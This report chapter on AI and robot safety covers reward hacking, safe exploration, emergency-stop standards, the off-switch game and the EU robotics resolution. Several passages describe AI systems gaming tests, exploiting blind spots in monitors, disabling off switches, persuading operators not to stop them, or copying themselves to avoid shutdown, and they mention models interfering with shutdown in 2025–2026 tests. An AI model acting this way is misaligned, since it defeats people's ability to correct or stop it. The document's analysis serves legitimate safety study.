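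Distributional shift is most dangerous when the system's confidence stays high. A speech recogniser trained on clear recordings may do badly on noisy ones and still assign high confidence to its output. If the cleaning robot could detect that it had never seen a dog, it could leave the dog alone and ask somebody what to do. Araiza-Illan and colleagues later made the same point about a vehicle that detects when its estimated position is wrong.

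### A vase in the way

In the paper's example of a side effect, the robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the reward is 10 points for delivering the box, minus 1 point per step, the direct route takes four steps and earns 6 points but breaks the vase. The route around the vase takes six steps and earns 4 points. The robot breaks the vase to save two steps because the reward function gives the vase no value.

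A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty of more than 2 points for breaking it. But the room may contain many other things that the robot could damage, including its walls and electrical sockets, and she is unlikely to think of them all. Amodei and colleagues therefore considered a general penalty for changing the environment. If λ is the penalty for each object the robot changes, the total is

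score = 10 − steps − λ × objects changed

The direct route changes two objects, the box and the vase, while the longer route changes only the box. The robot can also stay where it is, which scores 0.

| Plan | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the vase | 6 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Go round the vase | 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot does what the designer wants only if λ is between 2 and 4. A smaller value doesn't save the vase, and a larger one stops the robot from moving the box. The penalty protects objects that the designer never thought of, but she still has to choose its size.

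She also has to decide what counts as a change. If the robot compares the room with its starting state, it may resist changes that other people make. Suppose a colleague moves a chair during the job and the robot could put it back in two steps. With λ = 3, the robot gains a point by putting it back. Weld and Etzioni also used the starting state in their 1994 constraints, but they assumed that only the agent changes the world.

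A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The colleague would have moved the chair anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for leaving it there. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already holding a heavy box, since letting go could do harm. The result also depends on how the robot represents the room. For example, a spinning fan may count as constant or as changing all the time.

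Amodei and colleagues considered penalising the robot's power to cause change as well as the changes themselves, so that it would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One existing measure of such power is empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions can pass to its future surroundings. But empowerment is a poor guide to harm. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can only press it or not press it. Penalising empowerment could even lead a robot to smash a vase, because that removes its power to smash the vase later.

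### A wet mop near an outlet, treated as a learning problem

A robot that learns by reinforcement has to try actions whose results it can't predict, or it may never find a better way to mop. A common rule is to take the action with the best record most of the time and a random one now and then. Suppose the robot acts at random 1 per cent of the time, and that beside an outlet one of its 20 possible movements pushes the wet mop into it. Each decision beside an outlet then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of wetting it. If the robot makes 200 such decisions a night, it will wet an outlet about once every ten nights.

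A penalty of, say, 1,000 points for wetting an outlet would not reliably keep the robot from doing it. A robot that learns only from its own experience has to wet an outlet before it discovers the penalty. Even then, the penalty affects only the actions it chooses for their score, not those it takes at random.

A rare accident may also have too little effect on the average score. Suppose mopping beside an outlet usually earns 5 points, but one time in 1,000 it causes an accident that scores −1,000. Wiping with a dry cloth earns 3. The average for the mop is 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 4 points, so a robot that maximises its average score will use the mop. Amodei and colleagues describe methods that judge an action by its worst result, or that keep the probability of a very bad result small. A robot that planned for the worst case would choose the cloth.

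Simulation can prevent the first real accident, because the robot can wet a thousand simulated outlets before it enters a real office. This works only if someone has included the outlets, and what water does to them, in the simulation. Amodei and colleagues thought robots would probably always need some real-world exploration, since a simulator can't reproduce every complex situation.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested limits on exploration. In the middle of a tiled floor, the worst result of a mopping experiment might be a puddle, so the robot could experiment freely there. Near an electrical outlet, it could try only actions that an older, trusted controller could recover from. It could also ask a person before doing anything risky, but it might try too many things too quickly for anyone to check.

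Engineers often just program a system to avoid dangerous actions. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot helicopter that overrides its learned controller and climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. They thought this worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them in advance, but they doubted that designers could list every possible failure of an agent that runs a power grid.

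### The same mop in a risk assessment

A robot safety engineer would start with the hazard, whether or not the robot learns. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, describes a hazard record that lists who or what could be harmed, what would trigger the harm, which signals would reveal it and how severe it could be. For the mop, the trigger is water reaching live contacts. Someone who touches the wet robot or stands in the puddle could get a fatal shock. The useful signals are the mop's position and its distance from the nearest outlet.

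The engineer then chooses measures in the usual order, starting with design changes. A mechanical stop could keep the mop within 10 cm of the floor, below most wall outlets. Sealed housings would keep water away from the robot's battery and motors. The building's owner could fit splash-proof covers and a residual-current device, which cuts the power when it detects current leaking to earth. These measures don't depend on how well the robot has learned to mop.

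Some offices have outlets in the floor, so the engineer also needs exclusion zones. Suppose the robot moves at 0.3 m/s and takes 0.1 seconds to react, so it travels 3 cm before it starts braking and another 5 cm while braking. Its position estimate may be wrong by 10 cm, and the mop can splash 20 cm. The edge of the mop must then stay at least 3 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 38 cm from each outlet.

A separate monitor enforces the zone. It has its own position sensor and a short, fixed program. When the mop gets too close, the monitor takes control from the learned program. It has to stop the wheels, lift the mop and shut off the water, because a robot that just lost power might leave a wet mop on the outlet.

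In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) set out what a manufacturer would have to demonstrate about such a system. The robot must be safe as it is now, and no change it makes after learning may introduce a new hazard. If it can't change safely, it must be able to enter a fail-safe state safely. They also warned that too many constraints could make a system less safe overall. A robot barred from half the office, for instance, would leave spills there for people to slip on.

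Suppose the monitor misses one approach in 1,000. If the robot heads for an outlet every ten nights, a wet mop will reach one about once every 27 years. But a learning robot can make this estimate far too optimistic without any intent. If the monitor loses track of the mop under desks, the robot can work there without interruption and get more reward, so it will learn to spend more time where the monitor is least reliable.

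The two approaches overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. A limit on exploration is much like an exclusion zone, and a trusted controller that takes over is much like the engineer's monitor. The engineer can also use measures that don't depend on the robot's behaviour, such as a cover on the outlet. The machine-learning researchers wanted methods that would also protect against hazards nobody had listed.

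Amodei and colleagues cited Platzer's work on verifying aircraft controllers but no robot safety standard, although ISO 13482 had been published two years earlier. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the hazards in that standard include "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". Citing it would have shown readers that robot engineers had already recognised the problem, even if the standard did not solve it for robots that learn.

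Known remedies also need testing, which isn't always practical. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) describes plans to test cleaning robots for a park and a pedestrian underpass at a benchmarking event. The planners discussed electrical safety but decided that testing it at such an event was not feasible.

### Roomba jokes and engineers' replies

Journalists enjoyed the choice of robot. Splinter's *Google scientists are tackling the most dangerous AI out there* described the danger as "Roombas having accidents". Its reporter welcomed the paper as a break from "far-fetched concerns" such as superintelligence, although Amodei believed that the paper's problems were related to those concerns. Gizmodo Australia was amused that the researchers had worried about grandma's vase and not about a superintelligence that wants to enslave people. Engadget's *Google's AI fears are adorably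 mundane, for now* was more serious than its title, and pointed out that a robot trying new things, unlike software, can kill someone.

The robotics press mostly relayed the story. In *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns* on The Robot Report, Crowe (2016) repeated the five problems almost word for word and quoted no roboticist. Robohub, which had published Brooks's essay, carried a headline from the magazine *Wired*, *Forget Doomsday AI—Google Is Worried about Housekeeping Bots Gone Bad* (Perlongo, 2016). Because this coverage includes no reactions from roboticists, we can learn from it what editors thought would interest roboticists, but little about what roboticists thought of the paper.

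Amodei told Baum that AI researchers had responded more positively than he expected. Oren Etzioni, who had dismissed the threat of superintelligence, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was on the other side of the superintelligence debate and was equally pleased. In *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, Krakovna (2016) described the problems as relevant "from cleaning robots to higher-stakes applications". Both could support the paper without agreeing about superintelligence because the paper left it out of its argument.

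A fuller response from safety engineers came four years later. McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, called the paper "seminal" and translated parts of it into safety engineering terms, for example by equating avoiding negative side effects with avoiding hazards. They also reported that AI researchers and safety engineers both held events on "AI safety", but that attendance was too one-sided for the two groups to reach a real understanding.

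To show how the two groups could work together, McDermid and Jia used a program that had learned to recommend treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program sometimes recommended a sudden, large change in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Such a change can disturb the heart rhythm or send blood pressure dangerously high or low. The program recommended one for 35 per cent of patients, whereas doctors had made one for only 2.6 per cent. McDermid and Jia treated these changes as a hazard and derived from them a safety requirement for the next version. The changes are a harmful side effect, like the vase broken by the cleaning robot, and the engineers' method works well here because doctors already knew that they were dangerous.

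By then, York researchers had developed AMLAS, a procedure for collecting evidence that a machine-learning component is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to systems that learn from reward. Its example is a simulated vehicle that must reach its goal without hitting obstacles, running out of energy or staying too long in unsafe areas.

Researchers who train robots and similar systems still cite "Concrete Problems". *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, lists it beside several surveys of robot learning. Such citations don't show that the paper changed what researchers do. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) reported that research in this area had risen steeply over the previous five years, a period that began at about the time "Concrete Problems" appeared. But roboticists were using reinforcement learning well before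 that, as Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013) show in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*. Amodei and colleagues also described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of their five problems, so they probably deserve more credit for connecting the problems than for starting work on safe exploration.

Robot-learning researchers also face the practical difficulty of specifying a reward, which underlies the vase and covered-camera examples. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) notes that a robot, unlike a video game, comes with no suitable ready-made reward. El Mabsout (2025), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, wants to keep a robot from ever reaching a state that violates its safety goals. This is stricter than penalizing such states, which still lets the robot break the vase if doing so earns enough reward to outweigh the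 penalty.

### The people and institutions left out

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe of the AI Now Institute compared three of the five problems with real failures. They objected that AI safety researchers concentrate on what the developer controls, such as the reward and the training. Investigators of the accidents had found that how people and companies behaved around the machine often mattered more.

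In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, and the operator was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents in the United States, found that Uber's managers could check what operators had been doing but rarely did, and it named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. A machine-learning researcher could instead treat the crash as a question of how a car should behave without an attentive supervisor.

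Two years earlier, a Tesla driver using Autopilot had died when his car hit a truck in Florida. He could have overridden the system, so this safety feature technically worked. The Board listed his overreliance on the automation among the causes, along with Tesla's ineffective way of checking that drivers were paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe also questioned whether designers always want to avoid side effects. Netflix customers sued over the exposure of private viewing records in a contest to improve the company's recommendations. Netflix stood to gain from better recommendations, while its customers lost privacy. A penalty for side effects doesn't help if the person who sets its size benefits from keeping it low.

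Their example of the oversight problem was IBM's Watson, on which a Houston cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws kept the developers from using patient records, so they relied on medical guidelines and journal articles. When a new drug, tested on very few patients, changed the treatment of some lung cancers, Watson did not adjust its recommendations. The doctors never trusted it enough to use it on actual patients.

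The cases don't all match the definitions in "Concrete Problems". The Tesla, for example, was not learning by trying random actions, although the company did use data from customers' cars to improve its software. This mismatch supports Raji and Dobbe's view that real accidents rarely fit within one technical category.

Their criticism applies to the mop as well. An exclusion zone won't cover an outlet that an electrician has just installed if no one updates the robot's map. Somebody has to read the monitor's logs, and the people in the office may not want a robot to experiment around them. Robot risk assessment covers part of this through training and procedures, and roboethics covers consent. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that their methods could not replace extensive testing and careful thought about each system, and they listed privacy, fairness and policy as separate subjects that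 deserved research. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but a company that treated the five problems as a complete safety checklist would miss the failure at Uber.

Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer and now teaches at Delft, returned to the subject in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the International AI Safety Report from the standpoint of system safety.

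### An engineering problem or a parable?

If the cleaning robot is treated as a real engineering problem, some of its hazards have known remedies. Engineers know where outlets are and what water does to them, and they can cheaply keep the wet mop out with a cover or a mechanical stop. The owner can put the vase on a shelf, which solves part of that problem. Amodei was "pretty optimistic" that a real cleaning robot could learn what to throw away.

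He added that the robot was meant more as "kind of a parable". This fits the paper, in which Amodei and colleagues also used examples from power grids, advertising and speech recognition. The first follow-up tests, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), used simple simulated agents instead of robots to test side effects, reward gaming and safe exploration.

The example is most convincing for reward hacking. An outlet stays where it is after an engineer covers it, but a robot that maximises a flawed score will look for another loophole after she closes the first. Once it can no longer cover its camera, for example, it might push dirt under a rug. The engineer can keep adding safeguards, but the robot will keep searching for ways to score higher despite them.

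Reward hacking has since appeared on a large scale in coding agents. Developers often train and judge these agents with automatic tests, so passing the tests is the equivalent of the robot seeing no dirt. By 2025 and 2026, AI developers had described agents that edited the tests, wrote code that recognised the test cases, or made a program stop early so that it counted as a success. A coding agent can easily attempt a task thousands of times and may be able to edit the test files. A cleaning robot has far fewer chances to discover such tricks, and its owner can often see any dirt left behind.

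The engineers' remedies help up to a point. Developers can put the tests where the agent can't change them, which amounts to an exclusion zone. But if a developer uses three lists to test a program that should sort any list of numbers, the agent can pass by storing the three correct answers, and the program will fail on a fourth list. The developer can catch this by reading the code or trying lists the agent hasn't seen. When agents write more code than people can read, the developer has to decide which parts to check, as the cleaning robot's owner had to decide how often the robot should ask about a stray phone.

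## The emergency stop and the off-switch game

Covers and monitors sometimes fail, so almost every industrial machine also has an emergency stop, typically a red button that anyone nearby can press. European machinery law requires one, with only two specific exemptions, according to Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*. Engineers treat the button as a backup because it works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button. If that takes one second, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels a metre in the meantime.

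Researchers concerned about catastrophic AI risk worry instead that a machine pursuing a goal may have a reason to keep people from pressing the emergency stop button. In 2016 a group at Berkeley modeled this problem as a small mathematical game.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What the machine does | A palletising arm holding a box |
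|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses motor power at once | Brakes grip the joints wherever the arm happens to be |
| 1 | Stops under control, then loses motor power | The motors slow the arm, and the brakes then hold it |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps motor power | The motors hold the arm still, ready to continue |

A category 0 stop, which the manufacturer Schneider Electric describes as "an uncontrolled stop", isn't always the quickest. A heavy saw blade without a brake keeps spinning after it loses power, when its motor could have slowed it down faster. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows categories 0 and 1. It rules out category 2, which leaves the motors powered, so a fault could set them moving again.

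Motor drives often have these stops built in. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* match category 0 with the function STO (safe torque off) and category 1 with SS1-t, which gives the machine a fixed time to slow down. The drive then cuts the torque whether or not the machine has stopped.

### Why the stop is separate from the task software

The program that controls a factory robot's movements can't block an emergency stop. Pressing the button opens electrical contacts, and a safety relay or separate safety controller then cuts the power or starts a timed stop. Engineers keep the stop circuit separate from the task program because the program may be what has failed, and a frozen program couldn't pass a stop command to the motors. The separation also makes the stop circuit's reliability easier to estimate, because the circuit has few parts and stays the same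 when someone reprograms the robot.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives the emergency stop a default performance level of c, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The protective stop, which a gate switch or a scanner triggers automatically, has the stricter default of d. Level c permits up to three times as many dangerous failures per hour as level d. The difference makes sense because workers rely on the protective stop every time they open the gate, but on the emergency stop only when something else has gone wrong.

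The new edition also requires a "normal stop" for everyday use, such as at the end of a shift. It has to bring the robot to rest safely, for example without dropping what the gripper is holding. IBF Solutions says this should also reduce misuse of the emergency stop, which people press when they only want the robot to stand still. In September 2026 the European Union listed the new edition as a harmonised standard, so a robot that complies with it is presumed to meet the safety requirements of EU machinery law that the standard covers.

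### Russell's coffee-fetching robot

All of this assumes that the robot won't interfere with the button. Stuart Russell used the example of a robot that fetches coffee to explain why a machine with a goal might interfere: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

Suppose the robot scores 10 points for delivering the coffee and estimates a 5 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 9.5 points. If it can disable the switch and lose only 0.1 points for the delay, its expected score is 9.9, so it disables the switch.

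Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replied that a machine will protect itself anyway, because doing so helps it achieve whatever objective people did build in. LeCun is right that the coffee robot has no such instinct, but the result of the calculation doesn't depend on one. It does depend on the robot knowing about the switch, being able to disable it, and being scored only on coffee. A penalty of more than 0.4 points for disabling the switch would reverse the result, but the robot might then avoid the penalty by taking a route where nobody can reach the switch.

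### How the off-switch game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed a different remedy, which was to make the robot uncertain about its objective. Russell was one of the four researchers. Their robot aims to do what is best for a person, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It has one action in mind, such as throwing out a stack of papers, and three choices:

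- It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then either allows it or switches the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that the papers are rubbish, which makes throwing them out worth +10 to the person. With probability 0.4 she still needs them, and the action is worth −8. Acting at once is worth

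0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore does better by leaving its switch alone. The difference of 3.2 is the expected harm that the person prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure about the papers gains 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 by waiting.

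The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence. If she switched it off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 2.8, or 1.4. Nate Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to adjust a robot's score so that it would accept shutdown. At best, their robot was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

### When the person makes mistakes

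If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, she sometimes stops the good action and sometimes allows the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

This falls to 2.8 when e is about 35 per cent (3.2 / 9.2). If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring her.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 95 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 9.9e, so it overrides anyone who errs more than about 4 per cent of the time. This can be the right behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. But a wrongly confident robot would also override a competent adult.

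People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so in the paper's model the probability that the person allows an action rises with the action's value U. This probability is 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 5, she would stop the good action 12 per cent of the time and allow the bad one 17 per cent of the time, and waiting would be worth about 4.7. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped this formula and the assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, and showed that for any pattern of beliefs and errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

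Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this effect is stronger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. In the example above, a robot that loses more than 3.2 points by interrupting someone would stop asking.

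### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant to the decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a robot may then bypass even a person who reasons perfectly.

In one example, an AI assistant has a program that will delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

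| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which averages a score of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant's interests are fully aligned with the user's, since both get the same score, but it still acts without asking her half the time.

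In this case, if the assistant can tell her which program it has, she can decide correctly every time, and the average rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues also proved that a limited channel of communication can make an assistant defer less often than no channel at all. Giving the person more information can have the same effect. These results concern ideal players in a one-round game and don't show how often real systems would face such a choice.

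### Carey's objection

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of a robot with a wrong model of the person to future work. Carey (2017) studied this case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework that includes the off-switch game.

Carey's robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which value is correct. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, in which case the robot calculates that the gamble is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so it gambles whatever the person says.

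The fault coincides with the bad gamble 5 per cent of the time, which loses 2.5 points on average. Since nobody can win more than 2, no instructions from the person can make the robot worth using. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no benefit in obeying it. The robot is uncertain about its objective, as it should be according to the off-switch game, but every possibility it considers contains the same error.

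The result changes if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person orders the safe action, and a sound robot obeys and scores 1. A faulty robot starts the gamble, but she shuts it down before it does any damage, and the score is 0. The average is 0.9. However, if the faulty robot can bypass the point where the command works, the large losses return.

Carey tried to remove the robot's incentive to bypass the shutdown button. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly working robot switch itself off, so it does no work. Another idea is to give the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received by continuing. This works if bypassing the button leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even slightly, for example by reusing the button's parts.

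Carey concluded that designers should aim for a shutdown module that is small and simple, has code they can verify, and works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. Factory engineers reached much the same design long ago. Carey added that the robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, a requirement those engineers have not needed.

### "We can always just switch it off"

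In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said that people might keep intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but he still found the prospect of such machines humbling. Russell wrote in 2019 that "we can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response to his concerns among AI researchers. The last of Winfield's five "ifs" had been that people fail to pull the plug.

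An engineer can respond, more exactly, that a hardware stop doesn't need the robot's consent. The off-switch game is about whether a robot would choose to leave its switch working, but the designer of a robot cell puts the switch where the robot can't affect it. For a factory arm, this is a better solution than uncertainty about objectives. The stop depends on a few relays, not on a correct model of what people want, so it would halt Carey's faulty robot as promptly as a sound one.

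Russell answered that a superintelligent system would already have thought of the switch and taken steps to prevent its use. AlphaGo had defeated the best human players of the board game Go, and he compared switching off such a system to beating AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares". Without touching the switch, the system could persuade its operators that nothing was wrong, or do the damage before they noticed. Reliability figures for the stop circuit don't cover this, because they measure only what happens after someone presses the button. Even with perfect relays, the stop fails one time in ten if the system talks its operators out of pressing the button that often.

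A palletising robot can't try to prevent its own shutdown, because it has no concept of a button or an operator and no way to persuade anyone. A home robot that can plan and hold a conversation might delay its owner, but it has only one body to disable, and its battery will run down.

The reply fits software agents best. They have no motors to cut off, and their operators usually stop them with commands to a computer. An agent with enough access might change the program that carries out those commands, or start a copy of itself on another machine. Cutting the power also can't recall messages or payments it has already sent. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. Operators can still disconnect a whole data centre, but that stops everything else running there. Russell predicts that even this would fail against systems far more capable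 than people.

The engineers' principle is still useful for software agents. An operator can keep the agent's power supply, network connection and passwords under the control of a separate system that the agent can't reach. This is harder to arrange than in a factory, because much of the agent's usefulness comes from its access to other computers.

### Robots that fall when they lose power

The red button also depends on the machine being safe without power. A robot that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop can make such a robot fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

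Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, report that the average humanoid robot is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. They warn that a collapsing robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath. If the average robot's centre of mass drops by 0.75 metres, the fall releases about 485 joules (66 × 9.8 × 0.75). The ISO/TS 15066 force limit for a bump to the chest corresponds to about 1.6 joules. The fall releases about 300 times as much energy, though the person underneath wouldn't absorb all of it.

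Manufacturers have therefore changed what the button does. Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. MIT Technology Review describes a version with a time limit, in which Digit may drop what it is carrying and get down on all fours before it shuts off. The manual for the RBQ, a legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, describes an emergency stop that disables control and makes all the joints resist movement. It tells users to allow up to about a metre for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

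These solutions weaken the separation between the stop and the software. A balancing robot can get down safely only if the program that balances it still works, and that program may be what has failed. A time limit is a compromise, since shortening it gives better protection against a faulty program but makes a fall more likely. If the robot has two seconds to get down and a faulty program keeps it walking at 1 m/s, it covers another two metres before it loses power. Agility has also fitted a separate safety controller that meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025).

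In September 2026 Agility introduced Digit 5, which watches for people and stops, moves away or sits down when they come near. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, joked that it cowers. Lowering itself also gives the robot less far to fall. Earlier models had to work behind barriers, and Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) still notes that legged robots are less predictable near people than similar wheeled ones, and a bigger safety risk.

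The same problem arises for robots that don't need to balance, if stopping halfway through a job is dangerous. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that automation teams should define approved "exit states" for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when someone withdraws its permission to act.

### The planned standard, ISO 25785-1

No published ISO safety standard covers balancing robots in industry. In its proposal for a new one, ISO explained that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and that ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial workplaces. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover these robots. Agility proposed it, and the working group includes other manufacturers.

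The draft covers robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They include robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the working group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and let manufacturers decide how to reach it. One robot might kneel while another locks its joints. This leaves room for better designs, but each manufacturer will have to show that its own way of stopping is safe.

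As of June 2026, national experts were reviewing a committee draft of ISO 25785-1, with a wider vote and final approval still to come. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years, so publication is likely in 2028 at the earliest. A second part will deal with how integrators install these robots for particular jobs. Both parts are for workplaces that keep the public out, so neither will cover humanoids in homes.

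## A European Parliament resolution and an IEEE guideline that covered both concerns

Safety standards specify how a robot must stop, but they don't cover who pays if it hurts someone or how society should prepare for machines more capable than people. Between 2016 and 2019, the European Parliament and the engineers' association IEEE each addressed both questions in a single document.

The Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, but it can ask the European Commission to propose one, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. In January 2015 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots and AI. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, wrote the committee's draft.

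### From "the survival of the species" to "the long-term"

Delvaux (2016), in *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, warned that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, she wrote, this could threaten their ability to control their own creation and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". She put the warning in the recitals, the opening list of reasons for a resolution, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that request action.

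The European Parliament adopted the final text, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. It differs from the draft in several places relevant to this report.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beyond human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible "in the long-term", with no consequence named |
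| Research on risks | Short-term checks to find the real risks | Research into possible long-term risks and opportunities |
| Human control | No general demand | People must control intelligent machines at all times |
| Asimov's laws | For designers, makers and operators, until robots become self-aware, if ever | For designers, makers and operators, including those of robots that learn |
| Harm by a highly autonomous robot | The more it can learn or act alone, the less responsible other parties are | The more it can learn or act alone, the more responsible its trainer is |
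| "Electronic persons" | A status with rights and obligations | A possible status "in the long run", for paying damages |

Several members proposed changes to the warning about AI in amendments that the European Parliament published in October 2016. Three liberals, Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg, proposed deleting it. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, kept the statement that AI could surpass people but cut everything about control and survival. Delvaux herself replaced "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and kept the rest. The final wording combines Voss's cut with Delvaux's time frame, so it was probably a compromise between them. None of these members attached a reason to their amendments, so we can't tell whether they thought the danger was unreal, too distant or out of place in a text on civil liability.

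While others wanted a weaker text, Notis Marias, a Greek member, proposed adding a recital that cited Stephen Hawking's objections to the development of AI. The recital does not appear in the resolution.

The final resolution asked for more than Delvaux's draft, although the Parliament had cut the sentence in the recital that explained why such measures were needed. The draft had asked only for research with "short-term verification of the outcomes". The final text called for research into long-term risks and for a public dialogue "as soon as possible", and it added a demand for human control at all times.

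Both versions asked for a law covering developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a slightly longer horizon than the EURON roadmap's. Delvaux had also wanted the Commission to propose an update once robots with an unexpectedly high degree of autonomy became possible, but the final version dropped that request. It would have been a sensible way to handle the problem of fixed horizons, because it tied new rules to what machines could do rather than to a date.

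The final resolution also dropped the draft's recital on physical safety, which had mentioned faulty code, system failure and the hacking of connected robots. Instead, it covers safety in scattered paragraphs, such as those on tests in real surroundings and on the new risks that arise when more people work near robots. It also welcomes the ISO committee that writes robot standards.

Kalogeraki (2017), in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, summarised the plenary debate held the day before the vote. In her summary, the speakers discuss jobs, liability, data protection and medical robots, but none of them mentions losing control of AI. Delvaux was bitter about the result because the majority had removed her proposal to consider a basic income for people whose work robots might take. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* quotes her as complaining of a "coalition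 of the right, which refuses an open debate".

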